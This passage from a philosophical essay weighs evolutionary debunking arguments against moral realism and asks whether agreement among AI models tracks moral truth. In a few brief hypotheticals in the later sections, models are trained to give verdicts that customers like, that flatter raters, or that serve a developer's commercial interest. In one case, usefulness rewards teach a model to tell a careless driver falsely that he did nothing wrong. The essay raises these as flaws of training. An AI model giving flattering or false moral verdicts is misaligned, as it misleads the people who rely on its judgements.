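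The study found respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies, helping kin in 47, helping one's group in 44, reciprocity in 43, deference in 35, bravery in 32 and fair division in only 9, partly because the researchers didn't count general praise for sharing as fair division. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven values. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of them, so many of the gaps probably come from sparse records. The method also made positive results easy to get, because a mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and morality in 15 cultures, warns that research of this kind suffers from systematically missing data and unrepresentative samples.

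The most secure finding is that ethnographers hardly ever report a society that condemns any of these behaviours in general, which is still a striking amount of agreement. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry 2024) used software instead of human coders to extend the search to 256 societies, and again found most of the seven values in most of them.

Anthropologists call their version of the redundancy charge Galton's problem. Two societies may share a custom because one borrowed it from the other or because both inherited it from a common ancestor, so they don't provide two independent pieces of evidence. Curry and colleagues chose a sample designed to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that it doesn't eliminate it. Going from 60 societies to 256 adds cases, but the societies in the larger sample are more likely to be related to one another.

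Even if Galton's problem were perfectly solved, the societies' agreement would add little evidence for objective moral truth. In an interview for Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry attributes the agreement to people everywhere facing similar social problems and solving them with similar rules. Suppose 60 societies that had never met each discovered that life goes better when people repay their debts. Their agreement would be good evidence that repaying debts helps people cooperate. But they would have reached the same rule whether or not there is an objective duty to repay, so their agreement adds very little evidence for such a duty. A realist can avoid this conclusion by arguing that what helps people cooperate is connected with what is right, but that connection needs its own defence.

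A realist who treats universal approval as a sign of truth also has to accept everything people universally approve of. In the study, helping one's group includes favoring its members and siding with them in disputes, reciprocity includes revenge, and respect includes obedience to superiors. Many people today have doubts about all of these. The study also couldn't measure how societies rank the seven values when they conflict, although the researchers had the impression that some put family before the group and others put the group first. Two societies can therefore agree on all seven values and still disagree about whether to hand a guilty brother over to the authorities.

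In comments published with the article, other academics questioned whether cooperation covers all of morality. Paul Bloom pointed to rules about sex and the treatment of corpses. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. Both players valued fairness, but each preferred the version that paid them more. The one who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide them equally.

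### The trend towards liberal values

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues for moral realism from a different kind of convergence, in which many societies have moved towards liberalism and away from group favouritism, revenge and obedience. He uses "liberalism" for a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Most societies in recorded history were not liberal in this sense. But slavery is now illegal in every country, most of the world has abolished judicial torture, and women can vote almost everywhere that men can. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. In Europe, the murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

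Huemer thinks that evolutionary debunkers can't explain the shift toward liberal values. If liberal values helped people reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they didn't, evolution explains only the illiberal values of the past, and a liberal realist can accept that those are debunked. Opinion has also changed much too fast for liberal values to have spread because they recently became advantageous. Racial segregation was respectable in parts of the United States until the 1960s, and no one attributes the change since then to racists having fewer children.

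Culture can change quickly enough, but Huemer asks why it changed in this direction. Opinion on slavery, war, torture, women's suffrage and many other issues moved the same way for centuries, in nearly every part of the world, and the changes fit together into one coherent outlook, liberalism. We would not expect this pattern if moral opinion merely drifted. Each change could have a separate explanation, such as slavery not suiting industrial economies, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence that so many unrelated causes all favoured liberalism. Huemer's explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually been discovering this.

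Huemer assumes that people have some ability to recognise moral truths by reason, that emotion and upbringing distort their judgement, and that some people are slightly less biased than others. Those people don't need to see the whole moral truth. They notice a few of their society's errors and argue for a modest reform. They tend to have better arguments and more influence than their opponents, so the reform often succeeds, and the next generation starts from there. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but thought atheists should not be tolerated. Once people had accepted his position, they could more easily see that atheists should be tolerated too.

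Huemer compares learning morality from one's culture to learning science from it. Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old have never examined the evidence, and in another century they would have learned something false in the same way. They still know it, because their society reached the figure by a reliable method. In Huemer's view, people who learned from their culture that slavery is wrong can also know it, provided their culture reached that conclusion reliably.

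### Can self-interest and empathy explain the trend?

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) accepts that many societies have become more liberal but argues that this would not be surprising even if there were no objective moral truths. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed and killed, so they will support rules against these things whenever they have enough power to get them.

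Cofnas finds the same pattern long before modern liberalism. Nomadic hunter-gatherers don't let one man give orders to another, and they share the meat of large animals. Our ancestors probably once lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do, until the weaker men joined forces against them. Farming then led to large populations, armies and rulers who were much harder to overthrow than a bully in a band of a few dozen people. On this account, the liberal trend is partly a return to an older arrangement, and it has been slow because these rulers were so hard to overthrow.

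Self-interest can also explain why a practice declines when nobody's values have changed. Signs of violent injury appear on 13.4% of pre-Columbian hunter-gatherer skeletons, compared with 2.7% of those from Inca, Aztec and Maya cities. This is probably because states were better at preventing murder, not because city life taught people that it is wrong. War can decline without a change in values too, since two groups may keep fighting because neither can trust the other to stop. Cofnas quotes a warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people known for violence: "We are tired of fighting. We don't want to kill anymore."

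Cofnas appeals to empathy to explain why people also came to care about those with less power. Humans tend to respond to the suffering of people they have contact with unless fear or hatred prevents it. As life becomes safer, people have less to fear, and those who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it. A realist might say that empathy with slaves is a way of perceiving that slavery is wrong. Cofnas answers that empathy evolved because it led animals to help their kin and those likely to help in return, so we can explain empathy without moral truths.

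Other critics propose different causes. Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the historical record fits antirealism better than realism. According to Cofnas, Hopster also suggests that societies grow alike as they trade and join a global culture. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Testing Moral Progress* that growing wealth is a better predictor of how values vary than moral learning is. He also doubts that opinions are less varied than they were thousands of years ago, and thinks we have seen "change, not convergence".

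Huemer had rejected a version of the wealth explanation because rich aristocrats in the past were not liberal. Hanson's post suggests a reply. Rich societies have much lower birth rates than poor ones, even where rich people have about as many children as everyone else in their society. Wealth might likewise make a society liberal without making its richest members more liberal than their neighbours.

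Huemer can answer one of Cofnas's objections well. The American colonists demanded equality for themselves but not for their slaves, which Cofnas takes as a sign that they were pursuing their own interests. But Huemer's account predicts this kind of half-measure, as in Locke's treatment of atheists. What happened next also fits Huemer's account. In 1780 an enslaved woman later known as Elizabeth Freeman heard a reading of the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Self-interest explains why Freeman sued, but not why the court agreed with her. Cofnas presumes that a strong abolitionist movement had made the judges receptive, which raises the question of why so many people with nothing to gain had joined it.

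Huemer's best answer is that if empathy evolved to benefit kin and partners, we would expect it to favor them, so it doesn't explain why people would come to believe that strangers matter just as much. Liberal values are unusual in opposing the biases we would expect from evolution and culture, and Huemer thinks they look more like the result of reflection. Cofnas's reply also depends on the claim that empathy doesn't track moral truth, which he supports with an evolutionary debunking argument. A realist who rejects such arguments in general has no reason to accept this one.

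On the other hand, the trend has gone furthest where Cofnas's causes are strongest. Most societies now accept, at least in principle, that all their members are equals, but hardly any treat foreigners as equals. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought this was too much. Huemer can say that moral progress is unfinished, but Cofnas's account explains why it would be slower to include foreigners.

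The number of countries and issues involved adds less to Huemer's case than it first appears. Countries that learned liberal values from one another don't provide independent evidence for those values. This needn't undermine his case, since astronomers in Japan and Egypt also learned the Earth's age from others, but the evidence then depends on how reliable the process was where the ideas began. Likewise, changes on different issues are separate coincidences only if nothing connects them. If majorities gained power and people became safer and richer, those changes could have affected slavery, torture and voting rights together.

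Suppose the liberal trend would be 60% likely if people were gradually discovering moral truths, and 40% likely if only self-interest, empathy and wealth were at work. The trend would then multiply the odds of discovery by 1.5, taking someone who began undecided to 60%. Huemer would put the 40% figure far lower. Cofnas would put the two figures much closer together, since he concludes that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor antirealism. His explanation seems plausible enough to rule out a very low second figure, so the trend is at most modest evidence for realism. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly concludes that realists need a further argument to show that people converged for the right reasons.

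None of this shows that liberal values are mistaken, and it leaves untouched any argument that appeals to what slavery does to slaves.

### Does trust in people justify trust in models?

A realist who agrees with Huemer might reverse the parity argument. If human convergence tracks moral truth, and models agree with what humans have converged on, then perhaps we should trust the models too.

This works up to a point. A faithful copy of a reliable source is fairly reliable, as the 77% figure shows. If each model matched the consensus only 88% of the time, which is roughly how often Machidon's commercial models matched the human majority, the figure would still be 73%. But trusting the models this way is trusting people indirectly, and the models add no independent evidence.

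The inference also fails where people haven't converged. There is no consensus on euthanasia for a model to copy, and its answer may depend on which part of its training text it follows or on what its developer prefers. If several models agree on such a question, human convergence can't be the reason to trust them.

Huemer's account gives a further reason for caution. It implies that today's values are better than earlier ones, but Huemer says that more progress will follow and doesn't claim that we know the complete moral truth. Models that copy today's consensus would copy its remaining errors. In Huemer's account, values improve when people depart from the consensus because they have seen something wrong with it, whereas the models in the worked example depart from it only by copying it incorrectly.

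### Biology, culture and computation

*Why I am Optimistic About AI*, an online essay, makes the bolder claim that biological, cultural and computational processes have independently arrived at the same moral structure, and that the best explanation is that the structure is real. The essay calls this convergence "triangulation", after the way surveyors locate a point by taking bearings from several places. According to a closing note, the model Opus 4.6 wrote the essay and the person who posted it edited it heavily.

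Surveyors' bearings help locate a point only if they are taken separately. If one surveyor copies another's notebook, their lines will cross, but that isn't evidence of where the point is. Models learn from text written by people with a culture, although the essay describes them as systems without culture. Biology and culture aren't independent of each other either. Evolved preferences influence which rules people make, and Cofnas argues that rules have also influenced evolution. If early human groups punished bullies and cheats for hundreds of thousands of years, people disposed to follow the rules would have left more descendants. So biological evolution, culture and model training are successive stages in one history, and culture appears in it more than once.

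Culture is most clearly independent of biology where it opposes an evolved tendency. Huemer thinks this happens when a culture teaches that strangers are our equals. But in such cases culture and biology don't agree, so there is no convergence between them to explain.

The essay anticipates the objection about training data and replies that evolution, upbringing and training explain how minds converge on a morality, but not why that morality has the content it does. For models, though, training also explains the content, because they learned it from the text they were trained on. For humans, the theory of morality-as-cooperation offers at least a partial explanation, since it predicts which behaviours people will approve of.

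The essay also predicts that a model trained only on the writings of psychopaths would either become incoherent or reconstruct ordinary morality, because manipulating people requires an understanding of trust. No such experiment supports this prediction, and understanding a moral idea does not require accepting it. Pretraining would reward the model for predicting what psychopaths write, including what they write about other people's trust. A con man can know very well what his victims expect of a friend without thinking it wrong to let them down.

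## Could something else link training to moral truth, as realists say of evolution?

People's moral beliefs could match the moral truth even if that truth never influenced them. Two things often go together without either causing the other. Leaves change colour in autumn as the weather gets colder, and Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* asks us to suppose that the cold doesn't cause the change. The earth's tilt reduces both warmth and light, and the loss of light changes the leaves. Someone who felt the cold could still correctly predict the colour of the leaves.

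Realists who give third-factor replies say that something other than moral belief explains both what evolution favoured and what is good, so the two line up. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains why robust realists need such a reply. We usually explain a match between two sets of facts by saying that one set causes or consists in the other. Robust realists deny that our beliefs make moral claims true, and many also deny that moral truths cause anything. Without a third factor, they are like someone whose beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are nearly all true, although nothing connects that person with the village. Hartry Field used this comparison against realists about mathematics, and Lutz's *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology* describes how David Enoch applied the same problem to morality.

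The philosopher David Copp suggests that our moral beliefs need only be close enough to the truth for reflection to correct the remaining errors. Street objected that when we reflect, we test contaminated judgements against other contaminated judgements, but her objection matters less if many of those judgements are true.

### Survival, rights and pleasure

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls his explanation a "pre-established harmony", Leibniz's phrase for the agreement he thought God had arranged between mind and body. Enoch relies on evolution instead of God, and on the premise that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. For example, the belief that it is good to feed one's children spread because it helped keep children alive. If survival is good, feeding children is good to the extent that it helps them survive, so the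 belief is true even though its truth did not help it spread. Enoch can accept Street's adaptive link account and reject only her claim that tracking is the only relation a realist can assert.

Few people would deny Enoch's premise that survival is at least somewhat good, but it is too weak to support much. Horn points out in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* that the premise is compatible with a duty to sacrifice our lives for the beauty of nature, if beauty matters more than survival. Enoch has to explain why our moral outlook as a whole is roughly right, not just this part of it. He could add a claim about how much survival matters compared with other things, but more people would dispute that.

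Erik Wielenberg's third factor is a set of cognitive faculties, such as reason, that evolution gave humans because they were useful. His moral premise is that any creature with these faculties has rights. The faculties also produce the belief in rights, and nobody could hold that belief without them, so anyone who believes that there are rights is correct.

This reply is narrow because it doesn't establish which rights people have, or whether a newborn baby without these faculties has any. Moral Apologetics also objects that if reason evolved as a tool for survival, it is hard to see why having it makes someone valuable in themselves, any more than a monkey's skill at climbing does. That is a reason to ask for a defence of the premise, but it doesn't refute it, because a capacity's origin doesn't settle its moral importance.

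Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* starts from the premise that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. People pursue what they enjoy, so selection favoured ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and a good standing in their group. People also tend to judge that the things they enjoy are good. If pleasure is usually good, those judgements are usually true. On this account, evolution made certain things good for our ancestors by making them enjoy those things, and it also led them to think those things good, rather than teaching them about values that already existed. If we had evolved to enjoy different things, those would have been good for us instead, and we would probably have believed it.

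Skarsaune's premise is about what is good *for the person who feels the pleasure*. A father's delight in his daughter's recovery makes her recovery good for him, but it doesn't follow that strangers have any reason to care about her. Skarsaune distinguishes these claims, and the claim about strangers requires the further premise that everyone has a reason to promote pleasure and prevent pain. So his account supports beliefs about our own good more directly than beliefs about what we owe to others.

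Skarsaune also accepts that other evolved tendencies, such as retaliating and favouring our own group, may have misled us. But he thinks these tendencies are weaker, because people can reject them. Christian ethics tells people to love their enemies, and most people he knows reject the idea that outsiders matter less. It is much harder to stop believing that starving is bad.

Street anticipated this kind of reply. She argues that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature is averse to it, so the badness of pain depends on the creature's attitudes. Skarsaune answers that disliking a sensation is different from judging it to be bad, since an animal without any concept of badness can still be in pain. Realists can accept that what hurts us depends on our feelings and still deny that our moral judgements make themselves true.

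### Using moral beliefs to defend moral beliefs

Each of these replies depends on a moral premise that debunkers consider suspect. Selection would presumably have led us to think survival is good whether or not it is. Horn compares the realist to someone who discovers that a cult leader has brainwashed them into sharing his beliefs about the supernatural, which came from visions he had on a new drug. They can't find out whether the visions are reliable by checking them against their own beliefs, because the two would match even if the visions were unreliable.

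Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, bases the same objection on a general rule. If you have reason to doubt one of your faculties, you should judge its reliability only by evidence that doesn't depend on it. Someone who learns that a drug has impaired their mathematical thinking may rely on what they know about drugs, but not on their mathematical intuitions. An astrologer who reads in the stars that her horoscopes are reliable breaks this rule. Koon thinks that realists also break it if they defend moral judgement by assuming that goodness has something to do with well-being.

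Realists answer that we can't show that any basic faculty is reliable without using it. We think evolution gave us reliable eyesight because animals that failed to notice predators tended to get eaten. But we learned about predators and evolution by looking at things, and hardly anyone concludes from this that we should stop trusting our eyes.

Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, reject third-factor replies but defend realists against this charge of begging the question. If we could never rely on a belief that an opponent disputes, meeting a sceptic who doubts everything would leave us with no justified beliefs. If we needed independent evidence for every source of belief before using it, we would also need evidence for the source of that evidence, and so on without end. Korman and Locke therefore think we may trust our moral judgement,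 as we trust our senses and memory, until we get a reason not to.

Horn thinks the evolutionary story does give us such a reason, because the best explanation of our moral beliefs leaves their accuracy open, whereas the best explanation of our eyesight implies that it is fairly accurate. To show why this matters, he imagines that God tells you that a demon causes all your perceptions, but not whether the demon means to deceive you. You might notice that objects in your experience obey Newton's laws, add that real objects obey them too, and conclude that the demon is probably honest. This argument wouldn't be convincing, because everything you know about real objects came from the demon.

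Korman and Locke have a similar example that includes a third factor. Some Martians convince Jack that protons cause a certain kind of streak in cloud chambers, devices that make the paths of particles visible. Jack then finds out that the Martians know no physics and chose protons only because they like the sound of the word. Later, he learns in an ordinary way that someone has fired a proton through a chamber, and he concludes that there is a streak in it. He is right, and the proton explains both the streak and his belief. But he still shouldn't hold the belief, since he has only the Martians' word that protons cause streaks. Korman and Locke conclude that realists need to find a way for moral facts themselves to explain moral beliefs.

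They tentatively suggest that you should give up a belief if you think that no facts in its subject area explain it or depend on it. Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, replies that how the rule applies depends on how we divide facts into areas. Scientists believe that the sun will burn out in five billion years. No fact about the distant future explains their belief, but it is still a good belief because physical facts explain it. Killoren proposes that the subject matter of morality includes the ordinary facts that make acts right or wrong. When someone sees a hoodlum set fire to a cat, the cat's pain makes the act wrong and also leads the observer to think it wrong.

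Killoren's reply may get realists past this rule. But Jack could make the same defense by counting whatever produces streaks as part of their subject matter, and he should still give up his belief. Killoren himself says that realists also need a positive reason to accept his account.

Skarsaune avoids the charge differently, by not asserting that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. He argues that if they are, evolution has pushed many of our beliefs towards the truth, and if they aren't, we are wrong to think we have reason to take an aspirin for a headache, and many of our other beliefs are false too. Realists can accept this, because it would be true whether or not realism was. The argument shows that realism and evolution don't together force us into scepticism, but it doesn't help someone who has begun to wonder whether pain really is bad.

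The realists' reply therefore answers the complaint about circularity but can't restore confidence that someone has already lost. Darwin's bee-like people could also give Enoch's reply, saying that killing their brothers helps the hive survive, that survival is good, and that evolution has therefore led them to the truth about their duties. We may be right and they wrong, but a reply that both can give doesn't show who is right. The reply helps most with beliefs like the belief that pain is bad, because we are more confident of them than of any principle a debunker could use against them.

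### Models inherit the link through people

Models produce the verdict that it is wrong to starve children because people wrote that it is wrong, not because earlier models with the opposite verdict left fewer descendants. Companies do select among models in a way, dropping versions that do badly and building on those that do well. But to use this as Enoch uses natural selection, a realist would have to say that it is good for a model to stay on the market, which is much less plausible than saying that it is good for people to stay alive. Selection for commercial success could also favour whatever verdicts customers like to hear.

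Pleasure doesn't link training to moral truth either. A reward in training is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model, and it doesn't show that the model enjoys anything. Even if a model did enjoy giving the verdict that lying is wrong, Skarsaune's premise would imply only that giving the verdict was good for the model, not that lying was wrong. The model would be enjoying the act of judging, whereas people who enjoy food are enjoying the thing they judge to be good.

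So survival and pleasure can link models to moral truth only through the people whose writing and ratings the models learned from. A realist who wants a more direct link has to find a third factor in training itself.

### Approval, usefulness and the capacity to reason

Rater approval shapes models' verdicts directly, but a realist also needs a premise that connects approval with moral truth. Saying that acts are right because people approve of them would give up realism. Realists can instead say that the moral answers people approve of are usually correct, but this is a claim about how reliable people's moral judgement is, so it still relies on human opinion. It is also less plausible than Enoch's premise, because raters may prefer an answer that flatters them or one that is wrong but well written.

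Usefulness is a better candidate. Developers could reward a model's advice according to how well things went for everyone it affected, measured, for example, by their health and how they felt about their lives a year later. The moral premise would be that it is at least somewhat good for people's lives to go well. This is about as plausible as Enoch's premise and covers more of what people care about. The model would learn to recommend acts that benefit people, and if the premise is true, those acts would tend to be good. Because the reward would depend on what happened to people and not just on their moral opinions, the model's advice could add something to those opinions.

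Ordinary post-training doesn't reward answers for benefiting everyone. A rater who compares two answers can't see how acting on them would affect everyone. Companies also have more reason to please the person using a model than to benefit everyone else. For example, advice on how to evict a tenant may be very useful to a landlord even if it harms the tenant. Even developers who tried to measure benefits to everyone would have to use their own moral opinions to decide what counts as a good life and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

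A verdict can also be useful without being true. A driver whose carelessness caused an accident might recover better if a model told him he had done nothing wrong. Rewarding the model for helping him would then teach it to say something false. The premise about usefulness therefore applies better to advice about what to do than to judgements about what people have already done.

Wielenberg's reply suggests a third candidate, the capacity to reason. If anything with certain cognitive faculties has rights, and a model has those faculties, then the model is correct if it says that it has rights. This premise is more controversial than Enoch's, because many people who think that human reason is a basis for rights would hesitate to say the same about a system that might not feel anything. The other half of Wielenberg's argument is even harder to apply to models. Humans can't believe in rights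 without the faculties that give them rights, but a very simple computer program can print the sentence "I have rights", and developers could train equally capable models to affirm it or to deny it. Even if the argument worked, it would support only verdicts about whether there are rights and who has them, not verdicts about white lies or the death penalty.

Reasoning might help models more directly, by letting them work out moral truths much as they work out mathematical ones. A realist who says this is offering a tracking account, not a third-factor reply, and needs evidence that a model's reasoning can do more than rearrange the opinions it learned.

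### Responding to the facts of a case

Killoren's example of the cat suggests another direct link. He distinguishes the distant causes of a belief, such as evolution, from its immediate causes, such as what the observer sees. We can explain why eyesight is reliable by describing how it evolved or how the eye works. Similarly, we can ask which features of a particular case lead a model to its verdict. If you describe the burning of the cat, a capable model will condemn it, and if you add that the cat was a stuffed toy, the model will probably change its verdict. The pain you described explains the original verdict, and if the description is accurate, that pain also makes the act wrong. This link assumes that it is wrong to hurt an animal for fun, which is at least as plausible as Enoch's moral premise.

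Some models lack this link. The two small Llama models usually picked whichever option came first, and the order of the options has no moral importance. In more capable models, the link exists because training on human text made them sensitive to things like pain and promises. A debunker can still ask whether people were right to treat these things as important.

This limits what we can learn when models agree. Suppose five accountants apply the same tax code to a complicated estate and arrive at the same figure. If they worked separately, this is good evidence that the code requires that amount, but not that the code is fair. Similarly, if several models agree about a complicated case that nobody has written about, we may learn something new about what human moral standards imply. This evidence is weaker if the models make the same mistakes in applying the standards, as they often do on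 exam questions. However many models agree, their agreement gives us no additional reason to accept the standards themselves.

### Reliable at second hand

If a third-factor reply succeeds for humans, human moral opinion has some tendency to be true, and models that copy it well share that tendency. This answers the off-track charge but not the redundancy charge. As in the earlier worked example, agreement among copies cannot justify more confidence than the human consensus itself, however many copies agree.

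The replies also suggest which verdicts are most reliable. Skarsaune thinks that evolution pushed us towards the truth about matters such as food, health and happiness, but may have misled us where it encouraged revenge or hostility to outsiders. If he is right, we have good reason to trust models' agreement that it is bad for people to go hungry, but people don't need a model to learn that. They are more likely to want advice about punishment or immigration, where his reply gives them less reason to trust the human opinions that models learned from.

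### What post-training does to the link

Post-training can break the connection to moral truth that models inherit from people. Suppose a developer sells its services to meat producers and trains its model to say that factory farming is acceptable. Even if a third factor has given people broadly accurate beliefs about suffering, that factor doesn't explain the model's claim, because the developer would have rewarded the claim whether or not it was true.

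Developers can also strengthen the connection. They could recruit raters from many societies to reduce the skew towards rich Western countries. They could reward a model for keeping its verdict when only the wording or order of the options changes, so that it responds more to the facts of the case. They might also remove a bias that evolution gave people and models picked up from human writing. But to decide which verdicts are biased, developers would have to rely on their own moral judgement, and a debunker would question why they trust it.

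Suppose human opinion is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions. A model copies it perfectly, and post-training then reverses ten of the model's verdicts. If the developer chose those ten for reasons unconnected with moral truth, about eight of them were right before the change, so the model ends up right on about 74 questions. If the developer noticed ten real mistakes and corrected them, the model ends up right on 90. In both cases, the model disagrees with human opinion on ten questions, and if other companies make the same changes, all their models will agree.

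We therefore can't tell from the models' agreement whether post-training has made them better or worse. If it has made them better, that is because the developer noticed something most people had missed. Someone who doubts one of the ten new verdicts would learn more by asking for the developer's reasons than by consulting another model.

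## Does the argument prove too much?

A debunker who distrusts every moral judgement, including a developer's, still has to explain how anyone could find out that those judgements are unreliable. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that nobody could. On her view, either we know enough about morality to correct the mistakes evolution caused, or we have no reason to think it caused any.

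### Vavova's dilemma

Natural selection also favoured beliefs about cliffs and tigers for their usefulness, not their truth, yet they are mostly true, because false beliefs about such dangers tend to get animals killed. So Vavova thinks debunkers need a further premise, which she calls Gap: the true moral beliefs differ from the ones that help people reproduce. Most people, realists or not, would accept this. For example, hardly anyone thinks people have a duty to have as many children as possible, even though doing so would spread their genes.

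However, we can't accept Gap unless we already know something about what morality requires. If the debunker lets us rely on some moral beliefs, we can assume that pain is bad, notice that selection led us to think so, and use this belief and others like it to look for errors elsewhere. If the debunker makes us set aside every moral belief, then for all we know, morality requires exactly what helps people reproduce. In that case we can no longer accept Gap, and without it the evolutionary story gives us no reason to think we are mistaken.

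Vavova compares this to being shown two sealed boxes and asked how likely they are to contain the same sort of thing. If you know nothing about what is in either box, you can't say.

Debunkers object that assuming pain is bad begs the question, and they make the same objection to third-factor replies. Vavova doesn't try to settle that dispute, because she thinks the debunker's argument fails either way. But how far we could correct our moral beliefs depends on what we may assume. Someone who keeps only the belief that pain is bad has little basis for deciding whether criminals deserve to suffer.

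### What counts as a reason to think you are wrong

A debunker might answer that once we set our moral beliefs aside, we have no reason to think they are true, and that this is enough to discredit them. Vavova replies that this treats beliefs as discredited until we can show independently that they are true. Very few beliefs would meet that standard. For example, you can't prove that you are awake without relying on experiences you might be dreaming. An argument that used this standard would threaten all our beliefs and wouldn't need a premise about evolution.

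Vavova thinks debunkers should use a more ordinary standard, on which you may keep a belief until you get good reason to think it is mistaken. An optometrist who tests your colour vision can give you such a reason. You can't dismiss the result by pointing at a chair and saying it is blue and looks blue to you. But the optometrist can find the fault only by knowing the true colours of the test cards. A debunker who has set aside all moral beliefs has no moral truths to check our judgements against.

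Koon answers that you can sometimes learn that you are unreliable about a subject without knowing anything about it. Suppose a child hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she can tell where these fields are. He says no. She now has reason to distrust any guess she makes about them, although she has no idea what they are.

Koon thinks that learning that a belief has a random origin can have the same effect. Vavova considers someone who draws a name from a hat to find out who the 19th US president was. She says we distrust this method only because we already know that the draw has nothing to do with who was president. Koon replies with a roulette wheel on which each pocket stands for a different set of beliefs about some subject, and the sets largely contradict one another. Whichever set is true, most pockets contain many falsehoods. If the wheel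 is fair and has 40 pockets, the chance of landing on a completely true set is at most 1 in 40, and you can work this out without knowing what the subject is.

In Koon's view, the evolution of our moral instincts was like a spin of this wheel. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, yet chimpanzees are violent and dominated by males, while coalitions of females lead the more peaceful bonobos. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent from the south, where bonobos evolved. If a few thousand gorillas could make that much difference, small changes in our own past might have given us very different moral instincts. This is a better reply to Clarke-Doane than Darwin's hive bees, because it suggests that we could easily have had different moral beliefs, not just that we could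 have had them.

Koon seems right that the roulette calculation requires no moral premises. But it does require that evolution could easily have produced many different sets of beliefs, which is more plausible for some beliefs than for others. Koon grants that under almost any conditions, selection would have led us to care for our children and to see our own pain as bad. If so, the calculation gives us no reason to doubt those beliefs. It gives us more reason to doubt beliefs that could easily have been different, perhaps including those about rank, violence and outsiders.

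A debunker can still object that selection favoured even the shared moral beliefs because they were useful. But selection favoured beliefs about cliffs for the same reason, and the debunker faces Vavova's dilemma again when trying to explain why morality is different.

### Are beliefs about evidence in the same trouble?

Debunkers also rely on the evidential principle that you should give up a belief if you learn that the faculty behind it is probably unreliable. But selection presumably also shaped our sense of what counts as good evidence. If an evolutionary origin discredits moral beliefs, it may discredit this principle too, and then the debunking argument undermines one of its own premises. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" reply because it defends moral beliefs by pointing out that beliefs we are unwilling to give up have the same alleged fault.

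Koon first answers that scientists know much less about how our sense of evidence evolved than about how morality did. But he doesn't want debunkers to depend on this, because future research might go against them. Selection may have favoured rules such as "expect the future to be like the past" because they gave our ancestors true beliefs about their surroundings, or it may have favoured rules that helped members of a group agree, whether or not they were right. Either way, selection would not have favoured true beliefs about evidence itself.

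His main answer is a made-up case in which Eric reaches conclusions on several difficult moral questions and then learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, a drug that distorts people's reasoning about morality and about evidence. Eric sensibly suspends judgement on the moral questions. If the self-defeat objection were sound, he should have kept his conclusions, because the drug also casts doubt on the principle that led him to drop them. That can't be right, because if he can't trust his judgement about evidence either, he has even less reason to trust his moral conclusions.

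Koon also points out that most debunkers can accept the comparison between morality and evidence without contradicting themselves. Street, for example, thinks that truths about reasons for belief depend on our attitudes, just as moral truths do. The charge of inconsistency applies only to someone who uses a debunking argument against moral realism while remaining a realist about evidence.

Koon acknowledges that this defence has a drawback, since we will probably have to give up realism about evidence too if debunking arguments refute moral realism. Koon thinks this helps the moral realist only a tiny bit, but it may help more, because many people who could accept that cruelty is wrong only relative to human attitudes would find it much harder to accept a similar view of evidence. For example, dreams would be a bad way to find out who was president in 1880 even if everyone approved of learning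 history from them.

An antirealist can reply that history books are in fact right about presidents more often than dreams are, and that only the demand that we believe the more accurate source depends on our attitudes. This is a good reply, but it works because we can count how often a method gets presidents right, and there is no agreed way to do that for duties.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

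People often argue that agreement among models shows nothing new because the models learned from human text. This argument also proves too much. It isn't specific to morality, so it should apply equally to mathematics, where it would imply that models can tell us only what mathematicians already thought.

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no human had proved. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from an estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled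 the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

Alpöge guided the search, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Other results needed much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

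On 2 December Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Every whole number greater than 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in some larger number systems. Mathematicians measure the failure with an object called a class group. For one family of these systems, the imaginary quadratic fields, the conjecture predicts that for every odd prime p, the class group has on average exactly 2 elements that give the identity when p copies of the element are combined.

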